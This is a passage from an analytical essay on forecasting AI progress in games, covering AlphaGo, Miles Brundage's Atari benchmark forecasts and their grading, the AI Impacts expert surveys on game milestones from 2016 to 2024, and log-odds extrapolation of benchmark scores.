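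The budget explanation fits training and staff better. DeepMind used 50 GPUs to train the policy network for about three weeks, refine it for a day, and train the value network for a week. The same work would have taken one GPU roughly four years. OpenAI surveyed the computing power behind well-known AI results and found that large projects between 2014 and 2016 typically used 10 to 100 GPUs, so DeepMind's 50 was normal for a leading AI laboratory. However, *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes both the human design effort and the computing power for training as unprecedented among Go systems.

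Human game records turned out not to be essential. Brundage had written that nobody would know how much AlphaGo depended on them until DeepMind trained a version by self-play alone. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which after 40 days of training was far stronger than the version that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero also used better algorithms and a great deal of computing power, so its success does not show that the original AlphaGo could have succeeded without human games.

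Other programs were also improving quickly. Brundage reports that darkfmcts3 had gained two or three dan grades in a few months, and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016, about the level of AlphaGo with one GPU, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. Small teams were gaining several grades a year from neural networks, so the older trend would probably have steepened even without DeepMind. It is uncertain how soon they would have reached Lee's level, since they were still several grades below the full AlphaGo system.

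DeepMind's records would be the best evidence on whether the jump was sudden. One question raised on Issawiki is how good the second-best design was, and how many designs the team tried. If the ratings of successive internal versions rose in small steps as DeepMind added people and GPUs, outsiders saw a jump only because the company published late. If one change added several grades, Yudkowsky's reading would be stronger.

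In December 2014, DeepMind researchers described a policy network that won 11% of its games against the program Pachi without any search. The policy network in the 2016 AlphaGo paper won 85%, also without search. That is a gain of about 660 Elo points, or nearly three grades, in about a year. This was very fast by the standards of computer Go, but two results are too few to show whether the gain came in one step or many.

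The December 2014 paper also showed publicly that DeepMind was interested in Go, ten months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. A forecaster who noticed could have expected the handicap trend to steepen, and Bowling may have done so when he gave his limit of five years shortly after the paper. The forecaster would still have had to guess how much DeepMind would spend.

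## The Atari forecasts of 2016 and 2017

Atari games gave forecasters more data than Go did. From 2015, researchers tested new learning methods on the same few dozen games and published the scores, whereas Go forecasters had only occasional handicap matches. In April 2016, a month after his analysis of AlphaGo appeared, Miles Brundage plotted the Atari scores and extended them with both a straight line and an exponential curve. He made more forecasts in January 2017, with a confidence level for each, and graded them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018).

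### How the test works

The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. An agent, meaning a program that learns to play, receives the pixels on the screen and the score, and chooses joystick moves. The best-known early agent is DQN, or deep Q-network, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in February 2015. Its neural network estimates how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. As Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) explain in *Rainbow*, DQN compares that estimate with

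reward just received + γ × highest estimate for the next screen,

where γ is 0.99, so that later rewards count slightly less. It then adjusts the network to shrink the difference. DQN keeps its last million moves in memory and learns from random samples of them.

Researchers train a fresh copy of the agent on each of 49 to 57 games, usually with the same settings. They calculate the human-normalised score for each game and report the median or mean. This result describes the learning method, because no single trained copy plays all the games.

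The mean and the median can rank agents differently. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) compares an agent called A3C, which had a mean of 637% and a median of 107%, with a form of Q-learning that had a mean of 756% and a median of 59%. The Q-learning agent had the higher mean but was below human level on most games. The difference comes from a few games on which agents can score far more than people. Hessel and colleagues name Atlantis as one, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) names Video Pinball. The median over 57 games is the score on the 29th-best game, so it is not affected by extreme scores on a few games or by complete failure on the hardest ones.

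Even the median depends on how researchers start each game. With "no-op starts", the agent waits for a random number of moves, up to 30, before it plays. With "human starts", it takes over at a random point in a game that a human expert has begun. Human starts are harder because an agent can't simply repeat a memorised sequence of moves. DQN's median over 57 games is 79% with no-op starts and 68% with human starts. *Prioritized Experience Replay* reports a median of 48% for DQN in a comparison on 49 games.

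### The forecast for 2016

Brundage posted his graph on Twitter in April 2016, with a line and an exponential curve for both the mean and the median. He added that a serious version would include error bars. In May he wrote that, if Atari progress was fairly predictable, the best median with no-op starts would be "in the vicinity of 190-250%" by the end of the year. He read this range off the graph by eye, assuming that the result would fall between the line and the exponential curve.

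Two DeepMind papers from November 2016 supplied most of the evidence. One described PGQL, which combines two older learning methods. The other, *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), introduced an agent called UNREAL. While UNREAL learns to score points, it practises side tasks, such as changing the pixels in a chosen part of the screen.

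UNREAL's results came from trying 50 random combinations of settings on each game and averaging the three best. PGQL used the same settings for every game, although its reported results were the best of five runs. The prioritised dueling agent in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also kept its settings fixed across games.

| Agent | Settings | Starts | Median | Against 190–250% |
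|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGQL | Same for every game | Random | 146% | Below |
| Prioritised dueling | Same for every game | No-op | 172% | Below |
| UNREAL | Tuned for each game | Human | 250% | At the top |
| UNREAL | Tuned for each game | No-op | 331% | Above |

The starting condition listed for UNREAL comes from *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018). Jaderberg and colleagues reported only the 250% score. Under the no-op condition that Brundage had specified, the best agent scored either below or above his predicted range, depending on whether researchers could tune it for each game.

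Brundage's own verdict on the forecast changed. In January 2017 he called it "fairly accurate", because two recent DeepMind results were at roughly the bottom and top of his range. He also thought the higher result might point to exponential growth. In the 2018 review he put the best result of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% with settings tuned for each game. A median of 150% is well below his range, and below both the linear and exponential extrapolations.

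PGQL reached a mean score of 877%, and Brundage found that even his exponential extrapolation of the mean had been too slow. He had not made a prediction from his extrapolations of the mean in 2016, so there was no forecast to grade. He had expected means to grow faster than medians, but the size of the difference surprised him.

### A line and an exponential for 2017

In January 2017 Brundage extended the trends again, by eye. He gave an 80% chance that the best median at the end of the year would be between 300 and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400 and 500%. He also gave a 60% chance that the best mean would be between 1,500 and 4,000%, or 1.7 to 4.6 times the existing 877%.

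The scores of two agents determined how the median forecasts turned out. Rainbow, which DeepMind published in October 2017, combined DQN with six earlier improvements. Hessel and colleagues removed the improvements one at a time and found that the two most important were prioritised replay, in which the agent learns more often from moves whose results differed most from its estimates, and looking several rewards ahead instead of one. Rainbow used the same settings for all 57 games and trained on 200 million frames of each, as most earlier agents had. Its median was 223% with no-op starts.

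Ape-X appeared shortly before the end of the year and reached 434%. It kept several of Rainbow's components but collected far more experience. Horgan and colleagues ran 360 copies of each game at once, each on its own processor core, and sent the results to a single learner on a GPU. The learner trained mainly on the most surprising moves. In a test on six games, scores rose as the number of copies increased from 8 to 256, even though the learner made the same number of updates, so more varied experience helped in itself.

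| | Rainbow | Ape-X |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 200 million | 22.8 billion |
| The same at normal playing speed | 39 days | 12 years |
| Hardware per game | 1 GPU | 376 processor cores and 1 GPU |
| Training time | 10 days | 5 days |
| Median, no-op starts | 223% | 434% |
| Median, human starts | 153% | 358% |

Brundage counted both median forecasts as correct because he had set no limit on compute. He also counted the forecast for the mean as correct, citing a 2017 paper with means above 1,500%. The agents in that paper had used 300 million frames instead of the usual 100 or 200 million. Brundage consulted Marc Bellemare, lead author of the paper that introduced the Atari test. But Bellemare thought all three forecasts would fail if agents had to use the same compute. He wrote that comparing Ape-X with earlier agents was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers".

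### Why the result did not settle the curve

Brundage had chosen 300 to 500% because it covered both linear progress and exponential progress at a certain speed, so a score in that range would fit either. His starting point was about 250% at the end of 2016. Adding 150 percentage points a year or growing by 60% a year would both give 400% at the end of 2017. Ape-X's 434% could likewise reflect linear growth of 184 points a year or exponential growth of 74% a year. After one more year, the linear trend would have reached 618% and the exponential trend about 750%.

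The narrower range, 400 to 500%, was closer to a real test because Brundage associated it with exponential growth. Ape-X scored in that range, but it used more than a hundred times as much data per game as Rainbow, which might explain the whole difference between their scores. Brundage thought Rainbow might have reached 300% if DeepMind had run it for longer or added a few more improvements.

The starting point was also inconsistent with the rules Brundage used to grade the 2017 forecasts. The 250% was UNREAL's result with settings tuned for each game, and he excluded agents tuned in this way. If he had started from the prioritised dueling agent's 172%, the median would have had to grow by at least 74% in a year to reach his range.

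Rainbow allows a fairer comparison, because DQN, the prioritised dueling agent and Rainbow each trained on 200 million frames per game with one GPU. Their medians with no-op starts were 79%, 172% and 223%. If the dueling result dates from the middle of 2016, when the paper appeared at a conference, successive results are about 16 months apart. A straight line through the first two gives 172 + 93 = 265% for October 2017, and an exponential gives 172 × 172/79, or about 375%. Rainbow fell short of both. Dating the dueling result to 2015, when the paper first appeared online, would make the earlier growth faster and the shortfall larger.

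At equal compute, progress had slowed since 2016 whether measured against a linear or an exponential trend. The record median score kept rising quickly because DeepMind used far more data.

### Grading all the forecasts

Brundage's Brier score for his 2017 forecasts was 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 he would have received by answering 50% every time. The score covers twelve forecasts, including one about learning methods that he had marked as not applicable. Without that forecast, the score is 0.21.

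He concluded that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done better than those based on a few experts' opinions, his own intuition or the popularity of a research area. If compute does not matter, his conclusion holds, since the three forecasts of Atari scores average 0.12 and the other eight average 0.25. But if all three had failed, as Bellemare thought they would at equal compute, they would average 0.45, much worse than the rest, and the overall score would be 0.30. Two of the three also concerned the same number, so their success is weaker evidence than three separate successes would be.

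It was hard to determine whether another forecast had come true. Brundage had given a 70% chance that some agent would match A3C's score using 5% as much data. He judged from Rainbow's learning curve that Rainbow had done so. Bellemare at first put the figure at 7 to 8%, assuming that A3C had used 320 million frames. After comparing two other papers, he revised A3C's total to about a billion frames and agreed that the forecast was correct.

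All of Brundage's errors came from expecting too much progress. He gave a 70% probability to an impressive advance in transferring skills between tasks, 60% to speech recognition being essentially solved, and 60% to a program using deep learning finishing in the top three of a StarCraft tournament. The best such program came fourth. He pointed out that some of his forecasts had no upper limit, so they could not have been too low.

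### Montezuma's Revenge

His clearest failed forecast on Atari was for Montezuma's Revenge, where he gave a 70% chance that an agent would score more than 120% by the end of 2017. The game is difficult because a player has to take a long series of correct actions before receiving any reward. An agent that explores by making occasional random moves almost never completes the series, so it has almost no rewards to learn from.

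Brundage knew of scores close to 75%, the level that DeepMind counted as human, and expected them to keep rising. He later found that one run in a 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues had already scored well above 120%, but other runs of the same method did not match that score. He did not count isolated successes, and no agent reliably passed 120% in 2017. He attributed the mistake to trusting a few experts who were optimistic about AI.

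AI had beaten the game by March 2020 at the latest. Grace (2020) reported in *Atari early* that DeepMind announced that month that its agent, Agent57, beat the human baseline on all 57 games. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given such a result a 50% chance by 2026, according to AI Impacts. Beating the baseline means scoring over 100%, a slightly lower threshold than the 120% in Brundage's forecast.

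No one could have predicted this date from the median trend. An agent can double its score on its 29th-best game, which sets the median, without earning any points in Montezuma's Revenge. Rainbow and Ape-X raised the median while that game remained unsolved. A forecast of when agents will beat people at every game needs to use the trend in scores on the agents' worst games.

### Whether the median followed an S-curve

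Brundage expected scores to level off eventually, because each game ends after a fixed time, usually 30 minutes of play (108,000 frames). He did not estimate the ceiling, though he thought someone who knew the 57 games in detail could.

Later scores allow a rough test. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives game-by-game results for Agent57 and the newer MEME. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) gives the average human score and results for Rainbow and Ape-X. Eleven games appear in both lists, running alphabetically from Alien to Boxing. The table divides each agent's score by the human average, without subtracting the random-play score, and shows the median across these games.

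| Agent | Published | Frames per game | Median of eleven games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | October 2017 | 200 million | 146% |
| Ape-X | Late 2017 | 22.8 billion | 321% |
| Agent57 | March 2020 | 1 billion | 49% |
| Agent57 | March 2020 | 90 billion | 2,630% |
| MEME | September 2022 | 200 million | 1,040% |
| MEME | September 2022 | 1 billion | 1,310% |

For Rainbow and Ape-X, these figures are close to the medians for all 57 games with human starts, which are 153% and 358%. But the sample is small, and the newer agents may have had easier starts, so their figures are approximate.

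The Atari results show no sign of an S-curve by 2020. With human starts, the record median rose from DQN's 68% in February 2015 to Ape-X's 358% at the end of 2017. A straight line through those two results reaches about 580% in March 2020, and an exponential reaches about 1,290%. Agent57's 2,630% is roughly twice the exponential forecast and 4.5 times the linear one, which had seemed just as reasonable in 2016.

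This jump also depended on data. After a billion frames, Agent57 was below human level on most of the eleven games. After 90 billion, its median score across them was more than 26 times the human average. Results from a fixed amount of data are more informative about the learning methods. At 200 million frames, the median with human starts rose from 68% for DQN to 153% for Rainbow. Extending those results to September 2022 gives about 310% with a straight line and about 680% with an exponential. MEME reached roughly 1,040%. Both newer agents would still be above the exponential if their true medians were a third lower than the sample suggests.

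The slowdown at equal compute between 2016 and 2017 was therefore temporary, like the flat stretch in Go from 2012 to 2015. A forecaster who took it as the start of an S-curve and set the ceiling at twice Rainbow's level would have been badly wrong within five years. However, equal data does not quite mean equal compute, because a newer agent can do more calculation on each frame.

Scores in some individual games level off. In Boxing, Agent57 scored 98 after a billion frames and 99.9 after 90 billion, while MEME scored 99.8 and 99.9. The maximum is about 100 points and the human average is 9.6, so an agent cannot score much more than ten times the human average. In Seaquest, three of the four agents that *Agent57* (2020) compares scored exactly 999,999, and the other scored about one point less. Scores in Alien still had plenty of room to rise, since Agent57's increased from about 3,000 to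 253,000 with more data.

The median can keep rising until about half of the games reach their limits. When MEME had trained on 200 million frames, the middle game of the eleven was Boxing, which was already at its ceiling. After a billion frames, Alien had overtaken Boxing to become the middle game, so the median rose again. Fitting an S-curve to the median in 2017 would have revealed almost nothing about the median's ceiling, because the limits on individual games had hardly begun to affect the 29th-best score. Scores from individual games would have given a better estimate.

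### How to set the error bars

Brundage suggested in January 2017 that forecasters could base error bars on Farmer and Lafond's method, which uses a random walk with drift. Applied to median Atari scores, this model gives an exponential trend with uncertainty that grows over time.

Their formula for the average squared error also works for periods shorter than a year. In April 2016 a forecaster who started with DQN had about five quarterly changes (m) and was forecasting three quarters ahead (τ), which gives

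(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m) = 4/2 × (3 + 9/5) = 9.6.

A typical error is the square root of this, about 3.1 times one quarter's shock. The middle of Brundage's range on a logarithmic scale is 218%. If a typical shock changes the median by 10%, one typical error either side of that middle gives a range of 160 to 297%. His range of 190 to 250% would be about right only if quarterly shocks were as small as 4%.

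By January 2017 the forecaster had about eight quarterly changes to work from and was forecasting four quarters ahead, which reduces the typical error to 2.9 shocks. With the same 10% shocks, an 80% range around the middle of Brundage's forecast runs from about 270 to 560%. This is somewhat wider than his 300 to 500%, but Rainbow's 223% is still below it. The 10% figure is an assumption, because there were too few comparable results to estimate the size of the shocks well. The model is also only approximate for a record score, which can never fall.

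These error bars do not cover uncertainty about which results count. Allowing researchers to tune settings for each game raised the best median of 2016 from about 150% to 250%, and allowing unlimited data raised the best median of 2017 from 223% to 434%. A wider range would have hidden the problem, since a forecast of 200 to 500% would have been correct under either rule in 2017. Separate forecasts for a fixed number of frames and for unlimited data would have been more useful, like the several "states of the art" Brundage proposed tracking in 2015. In January 2017, though, a forecaster would have had several results at 200 million frames to extrapolate from, but almost none from agents trained on billions.

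## Game questions in the expert surveys, 2016 to 2026

Brundage based his Atari forecasts on his own reading of a graph. In May and June 2016, a few weeks after he posted them, Katja Grace and four colleagues asked hundreds of machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, seven of which concerned how well a program could play a game. Grace had earlier measured how fast chess and Go programs improve, but this time she was collecting researchers' judgements.

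### How the answers became dates

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would have no special reason to answer. Each respondent saw only some of the milestones, and 24 to 44 people answered each of the seven game questions.

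"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" cites a long study of political forecasting that found experts less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper suggests that AI researchers might do better because technological trends are more regular, citing Farmer and Lafond, and because researchers could use those trends in their answers.

Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. Either way, each person supplied three points, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them, the gamma distribution, which gives a probability F(t) that the milestone is feasible within t years. They then averaged the curves:

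group probability after t years = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t))/n.

The median date is the point at which this average reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's own answer. Suppose three people give a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 2, 4 and 30 years respectively, and each thinks its chance of arriving in a given year stays the same until it arrives. The average of their curves reaches 50% after about five years rather than four, because the third person's low probabilities reduce the average.

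This method also assumes that each person's forecast follows a gamma curve, which starts at zero today and eventually reaches 100%. It therefore cannot represent the view that a milestone may never happen or that it already has. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

### The seven questions

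The dates in the table add each median wait to June 2016, roughly the middle of the survey.

| Game | What the program had to do | Answers | Median wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best humans | 39 | 3 years | Mid-2019 |
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 years | Start of 2020 |
| StarCraft II | Beat the best humans at least half the time | 24 | 6 years | Mid-2022 |
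| Atari after 20 minutes | Beat human novices on half the games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge | 33 | 6.6 years | Start of 2023 |
| All Atari games | Beat professional game testers on every game, with no game-specific knowledge | 38 | 8.8 years | Early 2025 |
| An unfamiliar game | Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes | 44 | 12.4 years | Autumn 2028 |
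| Go with human practice | Beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 years | Start of 2034 |

In Angry Birds, a player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players act without taking turns and cannot see most of what the opponent is doing. For the unfamiliar game, the program could train on other games beforehand.

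The survey asked about Go two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. There was no longer any need to predict when a program would beat the best player, so Grace and colleagues limited how many games the program could practice on. They told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 in his life, so the program would have to learn from one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo had.

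### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues assigned respondents at random to one of two question forms. One asked for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other asked for its chance of happening by a given year. The form affected the answers to every forecasting question in the survey, and people asked for a year usually gave earlier dates. The two groups should have agreed on average, because someone who gives a milestone an even chance by 2026 should answer "2026" when asked for the year and "50%" when asked about 2026.

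The effect is easiest to measure on the survey's largest question, about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues' regression implies that respondents asked for a year expected a wait about 29% shorter than those asked for probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger effect in a 2019 survey, with waits 57% shorter. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form of question is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

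Small changes of wording affected the forecasts even more. Respondents in 2016 gave an aggregate forecast of 45 years until machines would outdo people at every task, but 122 years until machines could do every occupation, though the two questions are nearly the same.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review of the surveys for the magazine *Asterisk*, Scott Alexander suggests that most respondents had never thought about these questions and made up an answer on the spot. In one of his examples, taken from the milestones, some respondents gave 2020 as the year by which AI had an even chance of passing a test of image classification, while others gave 2026.

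The problem affects any attempt to grade the game forecasts, because Alexander's dates differ from those in the paper. He seems to have used the median answer among people asked for a year, which gives an earlier date than the paper's for five of the seven games and a slightly later one for Angry Birds and for all Atari games. The largest consequence is for a program that learns Go from 50,000 games, where the dates are nearly ten years apart. Such a program is overdue by Alexander's date of mid-2024, but has more than seven years left by the paper's.

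### What happened

The forecast for poker was the closest. In July 2019, about six months before the median forecast, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook announced Pluribus, a program that had beaten professionals, including a World Series champion, at six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Alexander reports that all three judges who graded the milestones accepted Pluribus as meeting the poker milestone.

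Pluribus did not play a tournament, though. Every player started each hand with the same number of chips, whereas World Series players must survive on their remaining chips while the compulsory bets rise. The milestone required only play good enough to win, so the judges' decision is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how well skill would carry over to a tournament.

Alexander counts the question about all Atari games as unmet in 2023. In his table he shortens it to beating "the best human Atari players", which is much harder than what Grace and colleagues asked. Their threshold was the performance of a professional game tester, and DeepMind's Agent57 passed it on all 57 games of the standard set in March 2020, about five years before the median date. Researchers in 2016 normally meant this set when they discussed Atari results. A strict reading of the question would cover all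 of the several hundred games released for the console, but it would be odd to judge the forecast by games that almost nobody tested AI systems on.

Alexander was right to leave StarCraft II open in 2023, because DeepMind's AlphaStar had not met the milestone's condition. In October 2019, more than two and a half years before the median date, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league in the game's public rankings, and stood above 99.8% of ranked players. But the best few players are much stronger than an ordinary Grandmaster, and DeepMind never staged a formal match against the world's best player like the one against Lee.

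The 20-minute Atari question was mostly about how little practice an agent needs. Grace and colleagues noted that DQN already beat professional testers on 47% of games, but after hundreds of hours of play. Researchers who later worked on faster learning settled on a limit of about two hours. In late 2021, an agent called EfficientZero achieved a median score slightly above the professional tester's on a set of 26 games within that limit. It therefore did well enough on half the games, but with six times as much play as the question allowed. The question asked about novices, who score lower than professionals, so EfficientZero might have met that standard somewhat sooner.

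DQN's standard training run lasts 39 days at normal playing speed, so the amount of play needed to match a tester on about half the games fell by a factor of roughly 470 in under seven years. At that exponential rate, a further sixfold drop would take two more years. This rough extrapolation puts the crossing date near the end of 2023, within a year of the survey's median. The agreement may be luck, because the extrapolation rests on only two data points, which come from different sets of games.

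Respondents had expected AI to succeed at Angry Birds first. Grace and colleagues described the milestone as the goal of an annual AI competition at IJCAI, a major AI conference. The 2016 respondents had been 90% sure that AI would win by 2023, but according to Alexander, the best humans were still ahead that year. The forecast had a Brier score of 0.81.

No well-known project has tried to learn Go from only 50,000 games. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both learned from millions of games against themselves. A program that learned from 50,000 would be interesting for research on learning, but playing Go well doesn't require one.

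| Game | Median date | Outcome | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not met by 2023 | At least 4 years too early |
| Poker | Start of 2020 | Pluribus, July 2019, in another format | 6 months too late |
| StarCraft II | Mid-2022 | Grandmaster level in 2019, condition not met by 2023 | At least 1 year too early |
| Atari after 20 minutes | Start of 2023 | Half the games after two hours in 2021, condition not met by 2023 | Too early, by at least a few months |
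| All Atari games | Early 2025 | Agent57, March 2020, on the standard 57 | 5 years too late |
| An unfamiliar game | Autumn 2028 | Not met by 2023 | Not yet due |
| Go with human practice | Start of 2034 | No serious attempt | Not yet due |

### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. AI Impacts, which ran it, counts 738 respondents, and Alexander reports that only 45 had also answered in 2016. The table gives Alexander's dates rather than the paper's because his are comparable between the two rounds.

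| Game | Year given in 2016 | Year given in 2022 | Wait in 2016 | Wait in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years | 2 years |
| StarCraft II | 2020 | 2025 | 4 years | 3 years |
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 3 years | 5 years |
| Atari after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | 5 years | 5 years |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 10 years | 5 years |
| An unfamiliar game | 2026 | 2032 | 10 years | 10 years |
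| Go with human practice | 2024.5 | 2032 | 8.5 years | 10 years |

The median wait across the seven games was five years in both surveys, although the waits for individual games changed. The surveys were six years apart, so the median predicted date moved six years later. People forecasting Go similarly kept answering "ten years" while the handicap fell from nine stones to four.

Alexander found a weaker version of this pattern across all 32 milestones, where the median date moved back three years. He compares it to Platt's Law, a joke that advanced AI is always thirty years away. In his view, respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and the same number sounds equally right six years later. The 2016 survey looked accurate because many of the medium-hard problems happened to be solved in about the number of years that sounded right to people.

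Poker is the most awkward result for the respondents. In 2022 they expected that a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker would arrive in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They gave the same year for success at all Atari games, seven years after Agent57. Some may have read the conditions strictly. Others may not have known about the programs, or may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, though a few respondents answered zero years.

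Alexander's best evidence against a misunderstanding is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey. The judges decided that it met five of the milestones, none of which were games. Respondents had expected those five to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Nobody could have thought these were trick questions about the past, yet the answers were just as inaccurate.

### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

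*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey in the series, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Almost all of its questions were the same as before, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The expected wait for most of the narrow milestones had shortened, in some cases by a lot. But TIME lists beating professionals at all Atari games among the milestones that respondents thought likely within the next ten years, so they were still treating it as a future event three and a half years after Agent57.

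AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, covers the survey's general questions but gives no dates for games. The survey team sent 19,874 invitations and analysed answers from 1,580 researchers. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because the team took names from conferences where those companies now publish less. This is a serious gap for forecasts about games, because a laboratory's own staff are the most likely to know that it is about to beat a game.

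The general forecasts moved differently from the game forecasts. The date for machines that outdo people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. From 2016 to 2022 this date moved only two years, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 37, while the game dates moved later as fast as time passed. The gap between tasks and occupations also remained. In 2024 the date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task.

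Part of any shift between survey rounds could come from different people responding. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by comparing the answers of 49 people with those the same people gave in 2016. The group's combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076 in little more than three years. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant.

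### Whether the errors ran in one direction

Of the five game milestones whose median dates from the 2016 survey have passed, programs reached two on time and missed three. If each had an independent 50% chance of being reached on time, two or fewer successes would occur half the time, so this result is not evidence that the forecasts were optimistic or pessimistic. Alexander reached the same conclusion about the 2016 milestones as a whole, with six forecasts too early and six too late.

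This verdict depends on counting Pluribus and Agent57 as successes. A grader who required a tournament for poker and every Atari game ever released would count no successes out of five. That would happen only 3% of the time if the forecasts were well calibrated, so the respondents would look clearly too optimistic. A grader who accepted Pluribus and Agent57 as well as AlphaStar's Grandmaster rank and EfficientZero's two hours would count four out of five and might call the respondents too pessimistic.

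By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than respondents to the 2022 survey expected and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the range that the respondents considered 90% likely. Most of these were language and programming tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether the respondents had become worse at judging games.

### Effort and difficulty

Respondents were poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Alexander calculates a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 respondents expected and the actual order. Respondents in both rounds expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first. The game has simple rules and a clear score, and it probably seemed easy compared with StarCraft.

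The amount of effort devoted to each question fits the game results better. Atari was DeepMind's standard test for new learning methods, and the laboratory trained Agent57 on 90 billion frames per game. StarCraft had a large DeepMind team, which got most of the way to the milestone within three and a half years of the survey. Angry Birds had an academic competition but no project on that scale. Researchers were optimising for two hours of play rather than the 20 minutes specified in the 20-minute question, and the Go question had no obvious sponsor.

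Money is a less convincing explanation. Training Pluribus cost less than $150 at ordinary cloud prices, but it depended on years of earlier poker research by people who knew the game well. Neither its makers nor Agent57's stood to win a large prize. Angry Birds had an annual contest aimed at exactly the survey's condition, but this did not produce an early win. A competition helps only if capable teams think winning it is worth their time.

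Five results are too few to separate the effect of effort from that of difficulty. Laboratories choose games they think they can win, so heavy effort is partly a sign that a problem has become tractable. The lengths of the forecasts also help explain why the forecast for Angry Birds was too early and the one for Atari too late. A program could have beaten the three-year Angry Birds forecast by at most three years but could miss it by any amount, whereas the Atari forecast of nearly nine years left plenty of room for an early success.

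Grace and colleagues asked when each milestone would be feasible, not when somebody would reach it. If DeepMind could have won at Angry Birds in 2019 by assigning a team to it, the respondents were right about the technology, even though their forecast is marked wrong in the table. No one can tell from the competition results whether DeepMind could have won. Respondents could better answer a question about what a team of a stated size could achieve by a stated date, but forecasters could grade the answers only for games that such a team had attempted.

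## Benchmark scores with a ceiling, 2021 to 2026

Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would reach various milestones, and graders then had to decide whether it had. From 2021, entrants in several forecasting contests instead predicted the best AI system's score on a particular benchmark on a particular day. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage that a system gets right. These forecasts are much easier to grade, but forecasters must again choose which curve to extrapolate. A score cannot pass 100%, so neither a straight line nor an exponential can describe its growth for long.

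### Fitting a line to the log-odds

A forecaster who knows the ceiling can fit a logistic curve without having to estimate the ceiling from early data. The simplest way is to write the score as a fraction p and convert it to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 10% has −2.2. The log-odds scale has no top or bottom, so a straight line on it never leads to an impossible score. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

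Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 10% in a year. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of 2.11, which adds 0.75 to the log-odds. The table extends this rise in three ways.

| Years after the 10% score | Straight line | Exponential | Line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 51% |
| 4 | 30% | 160% | 69% |
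| 5 | 35% | 320% | 82% |

After one year, the exponential and the log-odds line are one percentage point apart. The exponential passes 100% early in the fourth year. The log-odds line takes just under six years to reach 90%, and the straight line takes sixteen.

The log-odds forecast is sensitive to errors in low scores. If the first score should have been 4%, the forecast for the fifth year is 94%, and if it should have been 6%, the forecast is 64%. On a benchmark of 100 questions, either error amounts to one question. A score of zero has no log-odds. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so the forecaster has to rescale the score first. Faulty questions can also lower the ceiling. With a true ceiling of 90%, the example still gives 19% after one year, but 76% after five.

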